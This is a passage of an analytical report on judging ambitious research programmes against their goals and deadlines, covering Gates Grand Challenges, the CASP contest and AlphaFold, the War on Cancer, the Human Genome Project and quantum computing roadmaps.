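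In *How Do We Measure The Impact of Grand Challenges* (2015), Buchsbaum asked how a funder can avoid declaring failure too soon when the benefits may be 20 years away. He compared Grand Challenges to venture capital, where a few large successes pay for many failures, and predicted that the dengue project alone could save enough money to cover all of the programme's grants. If returns are this uneven, the percentage of projects that succeed is a poor measure of the programme's value.

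By the same reasoning, the programme's value depends heavily on how much credit it deserves for a single project. O'Neill had been working on *Wolbachia* since about 1990. The Australian government also supported his work, and an Indonesian charity, the Tahija Foundation, paid for the Yogyakarta trial. The Gates money probably brought the method forward by some years, though nobody can say how many, because O'Neill needed millions of dollars when the method's success was still very uncertain. This project is well known because it worked, so it is a poor basis for judging the other 43.

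### Scoring the first grants

Buchsbaum's 2014 scorecard is the nearest thing to a systematic evaluation. He classed nine of the 44 projects as on the way to development and ten as providing essential tools or knowledge for other development projects. The remaining 25 had done neither. Six months later he gave the combined share of the first two groups as 38%, although 19 out of 44 is 43%, which suggests that the boundaries between the groups were not firm.

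Buchsbaum considered the scorecard reasonably independent because the foundation chose projects for development without regard to where they came from. But the foundation still judged grants by whether it wanted to invest further, so a change in its priorities could make a successful grant count as a failure. The scorecard also had no comparison group, though the foundation could have followed the teams whose full proposals narrowly missed selection. The foundation's ten-year retrospective examined only 14 of the 44 projects and relied mainly on the scientists' own stories.

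Counting publications would not have solved the problem, as two of the projects show. Ralph Steinman, a Nobel laureate, produced a great deal of new knowledge about vaccines, but nobody had yet used it in a particular product, so Buchsbaum put his project in the lowest group. Douglas Young of Imperial College London failed to find the tuberculosis drugs he was looking for, but his team helped to show that the disease has a wide range of states rather than just active and latent ones, and other developers now rely on that work. A count of papers could not distinguish these two outcomes. It also could not show what the same laboratories would have published with other grants, or that the work on heat-stable vaccines had answered a question of little practical use.

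It is also hard to work out how many of the lives saved to credit to a particular grant. A related American programme helped Nepal introduce chlorhexidine, an antiseptic for cleaning newborns' umbilical cords. By one estimate, the antiseptic had saved 5,000 lives by 2014. Before the grant, researchers had already shown that it worked and that Nepal's health service could deliver it. The grant paid for the national rollout, so its contribution was to make the rollout happen sooner, and Buchsbaum admits that he does not know by how many years.

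In *Reflecting Back on a Grand Decade of Innovation* (2018), Buchsbaum suggested that the network of similar programmes in other countries might prove more valuable than the inventions. By then the network had funded more than 2,200 projects. That is evidence that other funders liked the format, but it doesn't show whether their projects worked.

### Technology or health systems

From the start, public health specialists objected that the list treated poor health as a shortage of inventions. By one estimate from the time, existing measures could have prevented two-thirds of child deaths. *A grander challenge*, a paper on the work of Makerere University in Uganda, argues that the greater task is to build the institutions and train the staff needed to deliver what medicine already offers. The NCRP, an American group that scrutinises charitable foundations, points out that the Victorians beat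 cholera by building sewers. David McCoy of Queen Mary University of London told HeraldNet that the main harm was "the opportunity cost", because the search for new solutions drew attention away from the barriers to using existing ones.

Gates (2005) answered the critics in a speech, *2005 World Health Assembly*. He said the world had eliminated smallpox without first eliminating poverty and could reduce malaria in the same way. He also asked researchers to plan for delivery from the start, so that new products would be cheap to make and easy to distribute and use. But he also said that more than 30 million children a year were not getting basic vaccines that already existed. This supports his critics, since the problem in those cases was delivery.

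The results since then partly support each side. The heat-stable vaccines support the critics, and so do some expensive toilets from the later grants. When the Indian city of Raichur installed several at about $8,000 each, residents refused to use them. The dengue project best supports Gates, because people benefit from the mosquitoes without visiting a clinic or taking a drug. The programme was also a small part of the foundation's spending, which exceeded $3 billion in 2014, and the foundation was paying for vaccine delivery too. McCoy's concern about attention is harder to answer, because nobody can measure the work on health systems that other funders might have supported instead.

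The foundation eventually moved closer to its critics' position. Mundel (2014) wrote in *Celebrating Ten Years of Grand Challenges* that one of the most important lessons of the decade was that "just focusing on the technology isn't enough."

### Protein structure prediction

Biologists trying to predict the shapes of proteins could tell whether they were making progress without waiting 15 years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers wanted to calculate it from the protein's amino acid sequence. Many claimed to have a method, but they usually tested it on proteins whose shapes they already knew.

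In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started a contest to settle such claims, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Like a common task, it tests entrants on hidden data. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes have not been published but which experimenters have just found or soon will. Teams receive only the sequences and must submit predicted shapes by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

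The main score is the global distance test. A computer lays the predicted shape over the real one and finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). If P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are these percentages, then

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

A prediction that puts 70% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all of them within 4 scores 90. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as roughly comparable to an experimental result. Because the score uses four distances, a model that gets the overall fold right but the details wrong earns partial credit, so the assessors could detect progress long before anyone came close to a full solution.

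For the hardest proteins, the highest typical score was only about 40 in 2016. Google DeepMind's system AlphaFold raised this to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 a redesigned version reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Moult told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved." Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

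The results of an evaluation would also have depended on its date here. In 2016, after 22 years of the contest, a reviewer might have concluded that the field had stalled. But the reviewer would have known exactly how far the field still had to go, which nobody knew about the Gates projects. When DeepMind made the breakthrough, other scientists accepted it within days because DeepMind had not chosen the test proteins or graded its own predictions.

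AlphaFold depended on data and computing power as well as on the CASP contest. DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures from a public archive that experimenters had been filling since 1971, and the company had far more computing power than most university groups. The contest gave DeepMind a well-defined goal and a way to prove it had succeeded.

AlphaFold's result in 2020 applied mainly to the shapes of single protein chains. It did not explain how a protein folds, and AlphaFold usually predicted one shape for proteins that switch between several. Predicting the shapes of RNA and of groups of proteins bound together, and how drugs bind, also remained difficult. The organisers responded in 2022 by dropping some older categories from the contest and adding RNA and drug-like molecules. The best RNA predictions that year came from teams that relied on human expertise and older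 methods rather than deep learning.

By then, single proteins had become too easy to predict for the results to distinguish the leading methods, so the newer categories were the main reason to continue the contest. The seventeenth round was due in 2026, but in 2025 *Science* reported that the contest's grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out.

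## The War on Cancer and the Human Genome Project

In 1969 American campaigners proposed to conquer cancer by 1976, underestimating how long it takes to turn biology into medicine. Congress passed a law in 1971 to expand cancer research. In 1988 a committee of scientists recommended a 15-year project to sequence the human genome, and that project finished more than two years early. The usual explanation for the difference is that the genome project was engineering with a known method, while the war on cancer was a search for unknown causes.

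### A cure by 1976

The Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer asked President Richard Nixon for more research money in *Mr. Nixon* (1969), an advertisement in the *Washington Post*, and suggested America's 200th birthday as the date for conquering the disease. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who believed that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. His optimism went well beyond the evidence in the advertisement, which was that drugs could cure four of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in 17 others.

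*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) gives most of the credit for the campaign to Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who wanted quick results for patients. James Holland, a cancer doctor, told Retro Report that when he once advised her that the field needed more basic science, she nearly exploded and replied that people needed medicine.

In 1970 the Senate appointed a panel of 13 scientists and 13 laymen. The panel acknowledged that nobody fully understood the nature of cancer, but argued that recent advances had opened far more promising lines of research than before. Scientists knew by then that smoking caused lung cancer and that viruses caused some cancers in animals, but not how a normal cell became cancerous.

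The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and most biomedical scientists opposed the legislation. According to Rettig, scientists were well aware that the path from research to treatment is long and uncertain. But the Senate passed its bill by 79 votes to 1, the House passed its own version by 350 to 5, and Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971.

The 1976 date came from the campaign, not the Act. The Act's formal goal was to develop and apply the means to reduce cancer's incidence, illness and deaths, as quoted in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021). Benno Schmidt, who had chaired the Senate's panel, denied that anyone was looking for a "magic bullet", according to the President's Cancer Panel's *Reflections On the 50th Anniversary of the National Cancer Act*. Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) reports that most cancer scientists knew a rapid cure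 was unrealistic. Judging the Act by the slogan is therefore unfair, though the slogan helped to get it passed.

Federal spending on cancer research was about $200 million in 1970, and the National Cancer Institute alone received $589 million for 1974. *Cancer Research and 90 Billion Metaphor* puts the institute's spending over roughly four decades after the Act at about $90 billion.

### The virus programme

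The institute's most ambitious attempt to direct discovery, the Special Virus Cancer Program, began in 1964, before the Act. Its staff looked for viruses that might cause human cancers, as some did in animals, because a vaccine might then prevent those cancers. They gave laboratories contracts for particular work, much as DARPA managers do, instead of waiting for scientists to propose their own projects.

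By 1973 other scientists were complaining so much that the institute's advisory board asked the geneticist Norton Zinder to lead a review. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarises his committee's findings. In the 1972 fiscal year the programme spent $42 million on 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each, while the average NIH grant in virology was $60,000. Contract reviewers generally held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, which the committee thought partly explained why some of the research was poor. The programme's targets had become vague while its budget kept growing, and it seemed to have become "an end in itself."

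Zinder's committee recommended phasing out every contract over three years and letting anyone compete for new ones. Outsiders would make up more than half of each review group. The committee also wanted to keep the service that supplied standard viruses, cells and chemicals, but open it to scientists outside the programme. The advisory board accepted the recommendations.

The committee did not object to the scientific idea and thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers. It was right, since hepatitis B causes liver cancer and human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical cancer, and vaccines now exist against both. But the programme had concentrated instead on retroviruses, which cause leukaemia and other cancers in animals. It also had no test to tell whether a researcher who had found no virus after five years was failing or about to succeed, whereas a DARPA manager can drop a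 team that misses its target.

Research on animal retroviruses proved valuable for other reasons. These viruses copy their genes from RNA into DNA and insert them into the cells they infect. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and two colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken retrovirus came from a normal gene in birds' own cells. Researchers then found that similar human genes can mutate into cancer-causing versions, called oncogenes, which help to cause many cancers without any virus. Retrovirus research also gave virologists the methods they needed to isolate the retrovirus that causes AIDS, which they did in 1983, two years after doctors reported the first cases.

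In a statement published by the Cancer History Project, Frank Rauscher, who directed the institute from 1972 to 1976, later called oncogenes perhaps one of the virus programme's most important legacies. He was defending his own record, and NIH also supported this work outside the contracts, spending about $58 million in 1972 on ordinary grants for cancer-related virology.

In 1974 two Nobel laureates, Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria, argued on national television that cancer research was being funded at the expense of other basic research. Schmidt replied that nobody could be sure of this, but he conceded in The Cancer Letter that it was "difficult to prove the contrary" when other institutes' budgets had fallen.

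### Were Americans losing the war?

Fifteen years after the Act, the statisticians Bailar and Smith asked in *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986) whether this effort had reduced the number of cancer deaths, and showed that the answer depended on the measure.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 278,562 (1962) | 433,795 (1982) | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 151.0 (1962) | 188.8 (1982) | +25% |
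| Deaths per 100,000, adjusted for age | 170.2 (1962) | 185.1 (1982) | +9% |
| Five-year survival of white patients, relative to the general population | 46.8% (1973) | 49.2% (1978) | +5% |

They preferred the third measure because the first two rise when a population grows or gets older. They thought survival rates were misleading. Suppose 100 people have dangerous tumours and 40 of them live for five years, so the survival rate is 40%. If screening then finds 50 more people with harmless growths that look like cancer under a microscope, 90 out of 150 survive and the rate rises to 60%, although nobody lives any longer. A real example came in 1974, when the wives of the president and vice president both had breast cancer and many more women went for screening. Reported cases jumped for a year, with no matching change in deaths.

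Bailar and Smith concluded that, by their preferred measure, the country was losing the war on cancer, and called for more research on prevention. They also criticised the institute for making a 50% survival rate its short-term goal. Its longer-term goal of halving the age-adjusted death rate by 2000 was sounder.

Their critics replied that doctors had not yet put recent findings into practice, and that a single rate for all cancers hid too much. The second objection had some merit. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) reported that between 1970 and 1994 the death rate fell by about 25% among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20% among older people. Better treatment had halved deaths from childhood cancers. But most people who die of cancer are old, and the overall rate was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970.

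The rate had peaked in 1991. Bailar and Gornik calculated that it had fallen only 1% by 1994 but predicted that it would keep falling, mainly because people were smoking less. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that by 2023 the rate had fallen 34% below its peak. That is a large improvement, but well short of the halving the institute had wanted by 2000.

*Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths. The figure is the number of deaths expected if death rates had stayed at their peak, minus the number that occurred. It does not show what caused the decline or what would have happened without the Act.

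### Why the death rate fell

In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) divide the credit for averting deaths from five common cancers among prevention, screening and treatment. They simulated the American population with and without each advance. Their totals differ from the Cancer Society's because they cover fewer cancers and a longer period.

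| Cancer | Deaths averted | Through prevention or screening | Through better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 3,390,000 | 60,000 |
| Breast (women) | 1,030,000 | 260,000 | 770,000 |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 740,000 | 200,000 |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 160,000 | Negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 4,750,000 | 1,200,000 |

The lung cancer deaths averted by prevention are all due to less smoking, which accounts for about 57% of all the deaths averted. Screening accounts for about 23% and treatment for 20%. Treatment's share across all cancers is probably higher, because the study leaves out several cancers for which treatment has improved most. Five-year survival for myeloma, a blood cancer, rose from 32% in the mid-1990s to 62% for recent patients. Deaths from melanoma fell by nearly 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, after new drugs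 arrived for advanced cases. The critics of 1986 were right that better treatments were coming, but some of those treatments took another 30 years to arrive.

Much of the largest gain had little to do with the Act. Goddard and colleagues compare actual smoking with Americans' habits before 1964, when the Surgeon General published a report on the dangers of smoking, seven years before Nixon signed the Act. The advisory board created to oversee the cancer programme did pass a resolution in November 1973 naming cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer, and asked the White House to publicise it. Four months later, The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution.

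### The genome project's plans

Human DNA is a chain of about three billion chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, and sequencing means reading their order. In 1985, Robert Sinsheimer, a university chancellor in California, convened the first serious discussion of sequencing the whole human genome. Many biologists thought the idea was crazy or premature. Only a small part of the genome codes for proteins, and critics expected the rest to reveal little. One of them, Martin Rechsteiner, called the project "hyped science", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*.

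The 1988 committee recommended spending about $200 million a year for 15 years. *The Human Genome Project* is an account by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who ran the project's funding at NIH, the Wellcome Trust (a British charity) and the US Department of Energy. It describes the plans that the two American agencies published in 1990, 1993 and 1998, each with numerical goals for about five years.

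The early goals were to make maps, because sequencing machines could read only a few hundred bases at a time and researchers needed landmarks to put the fragments in order. A genetic map places markers by how often parents pass them on together. Its unit is the centimorgan, the distance at which two markers separate in about 1% of eggs or sperm. A physical map records where short, recognisable stretches of DNA lie on the chromosomes.

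| | Target | Result | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of markers on the genetic map | 2–5 centimorgans | 1 centimorgan | September 1994 |
| Landmarks on the physical map | 30,000 | 52,000 | October 1998 |
| Bases sequenced per year | 500 million | About 1,400 million | November 2002 |
| Cost per finished base | $0.25 | About $0.09 | November 2002 |
| Mapped single-letter differences between people | 100,000 | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
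| Share of gene-containing DNA finished | 95% | About 98% | April 2003 |
| Accuracy of finished sequence | 99.99% | 99.99% | April 2003 |
| Completion | 2005 | 2003 | April 2003 |

These results look better partly because the planners kept revising the targets. In the 1998 plan, after eight years of experience, they set the figures for annual output and cost and moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Revising the targets was still good management, since each plan reflected what the laboratories had learned, and the revisions made the project harder rather than easier.

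Collins and colleagues say the Human Genome Project cost less than expected. The PricewaterhouseCoopers Endowment's *Managing "Big Science"* puts the cost at more than $3 billion, about the original estimate. The two accounts may differ because they treat inflation differently and count different work.

Planners of the Human Genome Project could calculate how much work remained. In the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories sequenced about 1,000 bases a day, so one laboratory would have needed more than 8,000 years to sequence the genome's three billion bases. At 1.4 billion finished bases a year, the same job takes a little over two years. It costs $750 million at $0.25 a base and $270 million at $0.09. Nobody could make a comparable calculation for cancer in 1971, because nobody knew how many discoveries it would take to get from the existing drugs to a cure.

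### Pilot projects and the final push

Before starting on the human genome at full scale, the laboratories sequenced smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a worm. The agencies then paid about a dozen centres for pilot projects in which the centres improved their enzymes, dyes, software and automation. In February 1999, nine years into the project, the laboratories had sequenced less than 15% of the human genome.

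That month Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, proposed to finish a rough draft by the spring of 2000, 18 months ahead of schedule. The centres would have to increase their output about tenfold within months. Attempts to more than double or triple output in a year had nearly always failed, and the new machines performed poorly for the first few months. The centres still had the draft ready by 26 June 2000.

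The genome centres all produced the same thing, so managers could compare their output and cost, and they phased out the centres that fell behind. To monitor quality, they had two other centres recheck randomly chosen files from each centre. NIH reviewed both the genome centres and the virus contractors, but only the genome centres had to meet standards that an outsider could easily check.

The agencies also set aside 3 to 5% of the budget to study the project's ethical, legal and social effects. More than 40 American states later passed laws against genetic discrimination, many using model wording from this research.

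### The Bermuda rules and Celera

Scientists normally keep their data until they publish. In 1991 the American agencies gave genome researchers six months to release theirs. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran two of the largest centres, persuaded the others to post any assembled stretch of more than about 1,000 to 2,000 bases within 24 hours. Researchers looking for a disease gene could use the sequence at once, and no centre could hold back its results to gain an advantage. The centres gave up the chance to analyse their own data first. Participants at a 2003 meeting asked users to respect and credit the centres' work.

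In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced its own plan to sequence the human genome. The public centres broke the genome into large pieces, mapped them and then sequenced each one. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used computers to reassemble it, with help from the public data. It planned to sell access to its results. Collins and colleagues saw this plan, rather than the difference in technique, as the main issue in the dispute. Attempts to merge the two efforts failed, but the two groups announced their drafts jointly in June 2000 and published them at the same time in February 2001.

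Celera's entry probably sped up the public project. Some centre directors had called for faster work since the mid-1990s, but the 18-month acceleration came only after the project had a rival. Collins and colleagues, who are not neutral on this question, mention Celera as just one of several reasons for the acceleration.

The economist Heidi Williams studied the effect of Celera's data restrictions by comparing genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had always been in the public domain. The restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, by 2003 at the latest. Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests by about 20 to 30%, and the gap lasted for years after they ended. She found similar results when she followed individual genes over time, which suggests that the gap did not arise just because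 Celera's genes were less interesting to begin with. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, she found no comparable effect from gene patents, so this result does not apply to every kind of property right.

### What the finished sequence left out

The 2003 sequence was complete only by the project's own definition, which covered the gene-containing part of the genome. About 8% of the genome remained unread. Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive, including the regions around the middle of each chromosome, and sequencing machines at the time could not distinguish one repeat from the next. Another consortium published the first gapless sequence of a human genome in 2022, using machines that read much longer stretches. If the project's 1990 plan had required every base, the project would have missed its 2005 deadline by 17 years.

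The medical benefits also came later than the genome project's leaders had hoped. In 2003 Collins and colleagues expected genome science to "soon begin revealing the mysteries" of inherited risk for heart disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and other conditions, and to let doctors tailor prescriptions to each patient. Researchers have since linked thousands of genetic differences to common diseases, but most of these change a person's risk only slightly, and few quickly led to new treatments. Progress was better for rare diseases with a single faulty gene and for some cancers, where doctors now choose certain drugs according to a tumour's mutations.

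### Deadlines for production and for discovery

The usual explanation fits the two famous deadlines. When a deadline is for production, people know what they have to make and how much of it, so they can measure what is left, and more money buys more output. Maher's *A Flood in Genomics* records, for example, that late in 2001 Collins could report that 55% of the genome was finished and another 42% was in draft. When a deadline is for discovery, such as a cure for cancer by 1976 or OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving alignment in four years, more money allows more attempts, but nobody knows how many will be enough.

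This contrast oversimplifies the two programmes. The genome project did have a known method, whose basic chemistry dated from the 1970s and stayed in use until the end. But Collins and colleagues say that without new technology they would not have come close to finishing. Their planners were relying on inventions that did not yet exist. This was less risky than relying on the discovery of a cure, because many small improvements could each make sequencing somewhat cheaper, and no single one had to succeed.

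Smoking, the cause of cancer that mattered most for the later fall in deaths, was already known to be a cause in 1971. The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and a government could have set dated targets for that decline and measured progress every year. Success was far from certain, because the government would have faced the tobacco industry and millions of people with an addiction, but these obstacles were political and social rather than scientific. Campaigners who wanted a cure had less reason to choose this goal, although meeting it would have saved more lives than most of the research.

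Both programmes also failed to deliver discoveries they had promised. People judge the genome project by the sequence, which it promised by a set date, and seldom hold its medical forecasts against it, because those had no deadline. If its founders had promised Congress a cure for diabetes by 2005, historians might now group it with the war on cancer.

The United States again has a cancer goal with a deadline, which is to halve the age-adjusted death rate in the 25 years to 2047. The rate has been falling by 1.5% a year, and at that pace it would fall by about 31% over the period. Halving it requires a fall of about 2.7% a year. Wider use of existing methods could make up some of the difference. Screening heavy smokers with low-dose scans reduces their odds of dying from lung cancer by 16 to 24%, according to Siegel and colleagues, but in 2022 only 18% of the people eligible had been screened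 in the past year.

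## Roadmaps for quantum computing and molecular nanotechnology

The genome planners started with machines that could already read DNA, though slowly, whereas researchers in quantum computing and molecular nanotechnology wrote roadmaps for machines that nobody had built. Quantum computing researchers missed the dates in their 2002 roadmap by more than a decade, yet governments and companies now spend billions of dollars on the field. The 2007 roadmap for molecular nanotechnology attracted very little money for its main goal, a factory that assembles products molecule by molecule, although chemists and biologists have since made some of the parts.

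### DiVincenzo's criteria

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum equivalent, can be in a combination of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where |a|² and |b|² are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ such numbers, and a quantum computer can exploit this for certain problems. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers. A machine that could run it on large enough numbers would break much of the encryption that banks and governments use.

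Early theorists described quantum computers only as equations. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, objected that computers consist of physical apparatus. According to *Quantum Information is Physical*, his criticism prompted others to propose actual devices, which experimenters could then criticise. That paper also contains an early version of five criteria for a quantum computer. David DiVincenzo, also at IBM, gave the standard version in 2000. DiVincenzo, in *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation*, asks for:

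1. a physical system that can grow to many qubits, with properties that the builders know accurately;
2. a way to set the qubits to a known starting state, such as all zeros;
3. qubits that keep their quantum state for much longer than one operation takes;
4. a set of basic operations that together can carry out any quantum computation;
5. a way to measure individual qubits.

Two further criteria cover sending quantum information from one place to another.

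The criteria applied equally to atoms, light and electrical circuits, and they helped to expose bad proposals. DiVincenzo describes two tiny semiconductor traps that share one electron. Together they form only one qubit, rather than one per trap, because some of the combinations of states that two qubits would need are physically impossible. Similar reasoning had already ruled out several proposals.

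### The American roadmap

In 2002 a panel of experts wrote a roadmap for ARDA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, and updated it in 2004. The panel graded each family of hardware against all seven criteria, using colours much as chipmakers did in their roadmap. Green meant experimenters had shown the approach could work, yellow meant someone had proposed a plausible method, and red meant nobody knew of one. Trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields, were green for starting states, operations and measurement, but only yellow for scaling to many qubits.

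The grades were most useful in judging nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses radio pulses to control the nuclei of molecules in a liquid. It had produced the field's most famous result in 2001, when a team used Shor's algorithm to factor 15. The panel still marked it red for scaling to many qubits. DiVincenzo had already warned that it could not scale without new ways of cooling the nuclei, and companies are not pursuing it today. Without agreed criteria, funders might have backed the approach with the best demonstration. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm*, from 2006, confirms that other evaluators also used the criteria to compare hardware.

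### Error correction and the threshold

Noise constantly disturbs qubits, so a long computation needs error correction. The machine spreads the state of one logical qubit over several physical ones. It checks for errors by measuring extra qubits that show whether neighbouring ones still agree, without revealing their values. Reading the neighbouring qubits directly would destroy their combination of 0 and 1.

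The extra operations are themselves faulty, so error correction can add more errors than it removes. Theorists proved in the late 1990s that it comes out ahead once the error rate of each operation is below a certain threshold. In a concatenated code, engineers encode a qubit in a small group of qubits, then encode each member of the group in the same way, and so on. After k levels, the error rate is roughly

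pₖ = pₜ × (p ÷ pₜ)^(2ᵏ)

where p is the error rate of a physical operation and pₜ is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000. If physical operations fail once in 100,000 times, one level of encoding cuts the rate to one in a million, two levels to one in 100 million, and three to one in a trillion. If they fail twice in 10,000 times, each level makes the error rate worse.

An experiment that gets below the threshold is therefore a much better sign of progress than a machine with more qubits. It also tests nearly all the requirements at once because, as DiVincenzo pointed out, almost all of his first five criteria had to be met before anyone could reasonably test error correction.

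The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov doubted that the theorem would ever apply to a real machine. *State of the Art and Prospects for Quantum Computing* (Dyakonov, 2012) lists the theorem's assumptions, including that errors in different places are unrelated and that qubits do not disturb one another when they should not. Nobody had worked out how precisely a machine would have to satisfy most of these assumptions. Dyakonov also objected that experimenters had corrected only large errors they had introduced on purpose, whereas real noise makes a qubit drift slightly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Dyakonov had no general principle to explain why large quantum computers should be impossible (Aaronson, *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*). Aaronson was right about this, but large quantum computers could still be impractical even if no law of physics rules them out.

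Google's researchers answered much of Dyakonov's objection in 2024. They stored a logical qubit in progressively larger grids of physical qubits, subject to the machine's own noise, and each enlargement roughly halved the error rate. The largest version used 101 physical qubits and kept its state more than twice as long as its best physical qubit.

Theorists had meanwhile raised the error rate that quantum error correction can tolerate. Dyakonov gave the threshold as between one error in a million operations and one in 10,000. Later codes, including the one Google used, tolerate about one in 100.

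### Planned and actual dates

The table compares the American goals, and one from *The European Quantum Technologies Roadmap* (2017), with the first results that clearly met them.

| Goal | Planned for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encode a logical qubit and correct it repeatedly | 2007 | 2011 for one type of error, 2021 for both types |
| Transfer a logical qubit to other physical qubits with high fidelity | 2007 | 2024 |
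| Run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using every operation that fault tolerance requires | 2012 | 2024–25 |
| Make a logical qubit that outperforms its parts (European goal) | About 2022 | 2023–24 |

The date for the third goal comes from *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan that scientists at American national laboratories wrote for the Department of Energy. It places the first tiny end-to-end fault-tolerant computations in 2024 and 2025. The American panel had specified a concatenated code, but many groups have since adopted other codes, so they have achieved the goal's purpose without always following its wording.

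In 2012 Dyakonov called the expectations for that goal "wildly off the mark", and he repeated the judgement in *When will we have a quantum computer?* (2019). He was right about the dates, and he also saw that going from five qubits to 50 was a different kind of problem from getting the first five to work. But the panel had chosen the right steps, and researchers did eventually take them. The later European forecast was off by only a year or two, probably because far more experimental results were available by 2017.

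### Company roadmaps in 2026

Companies now write the most detailed quantum roadmaps. IBM plans to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing over five years (IBM, 2026). Its roadmap shows how a company can meet most of its target dates while changing what it planned to deliver by them.

| Promise | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM: a chip with more than 1,000 qubits | 2023 | Kept |
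| IBM: Kookaburra, a machine with more than 4,000 qubits | 2025 | Redefined as a single module for error correction, with a new date of 2026 |
| IBM: an error decoder fast enough for real use | 2026 | Reached a year early |
| IBM: nine linked Nighthawk processors | 2027 | Redefined as two larger processors with the same total number of qubits |
| IBM: Starling, with 200 logical qubits | 2029 | Date unchanged |
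| Quantinuum: Helios, a trapped-ion machine | 2025 | Kept, with 98 qubits |
| IonQ: 64 "algorithmic qubits" | 2025 | Kept, by a measure that IonQ devised |

Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 120 qubit processor and software stack* reports the early decoder, which must interpret error measurements faster than new errors build up. IBM changed its plan for Nighthawk in November 2026. Each processor will now have more than 500 qubits instead of 120, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (Holwerda, 2026). The new version should run 10,000 operations, which matches the 2027 target reported earlier in The Quantum Insider's *IBM Announces Nighthawk And Latest Heron Are Now Available*. The change looks like sensible engineering, but it also postpones a test of whether IBM can link many processors.

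In June 2025, IBM published its plan for a quantum computer called Starling and the machines leading up to it. Ars Technica's *IBM is now detailing what its first quantum compute system will look like* (2025) gives the target as 100 million operations without error. In August 2026, IBM announced that it had joined two of the cooling modules such a machine would need, and it still expected to deliver Starling in 2029. Google's roadmap has six milestones, of which it has reached two. It beat an ordinary supercomputer on a contrived task in 2019, and in 2023 it showed that a larger error-correcting code could reduce errors. The later milestones have no firm dates, so it is hard to tell whether Google is behind schedule.

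Companies could easily advertise a target number of physical qubits, but that number was a poor proxy for useful computation. Bennink and colleagues instead count logical qubits and "hard" logical operations, which an error-correcting code cannot perform directly. Each hard operation typically takes 100 to 1,000 elementary operations. Today's best machines can perform about 5,000 elementary operations on about 100 physical qubits. A scientifically important calculation needs roughly a billion hard operations, or up to a trillion elementary ones, which is 200 million times as many as today's best machines can perform.

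Bennink and colleagues expect the best quantum computer to have 25 to 100 logical qubits in 2028, 60 to 200 in 2029, and 1,000 to 2,000 between 2031 and 2033. They think it could perform up to ten million hard operations in 2029. If IBM counts operations similarly, its target for Starling is ten times that maximum. The forecast draws on company roadmaps, and the laboratories that wrote it hope to house the machines, so it is not independent of the companies.

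The amount of hardware needed has also been falling. In 2019 researchers estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size that much encryption relies on, would take 20 million physical qubits. *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025) puts the number at about one million. Designs for large machines now use between 72 and 584 physical qubits per logical qubit, depending heavily on how good the physical qubits are. Better theory can therefore bring a useful machine closer even when the hardware does not improve.

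### DARPA's test for a useful machine

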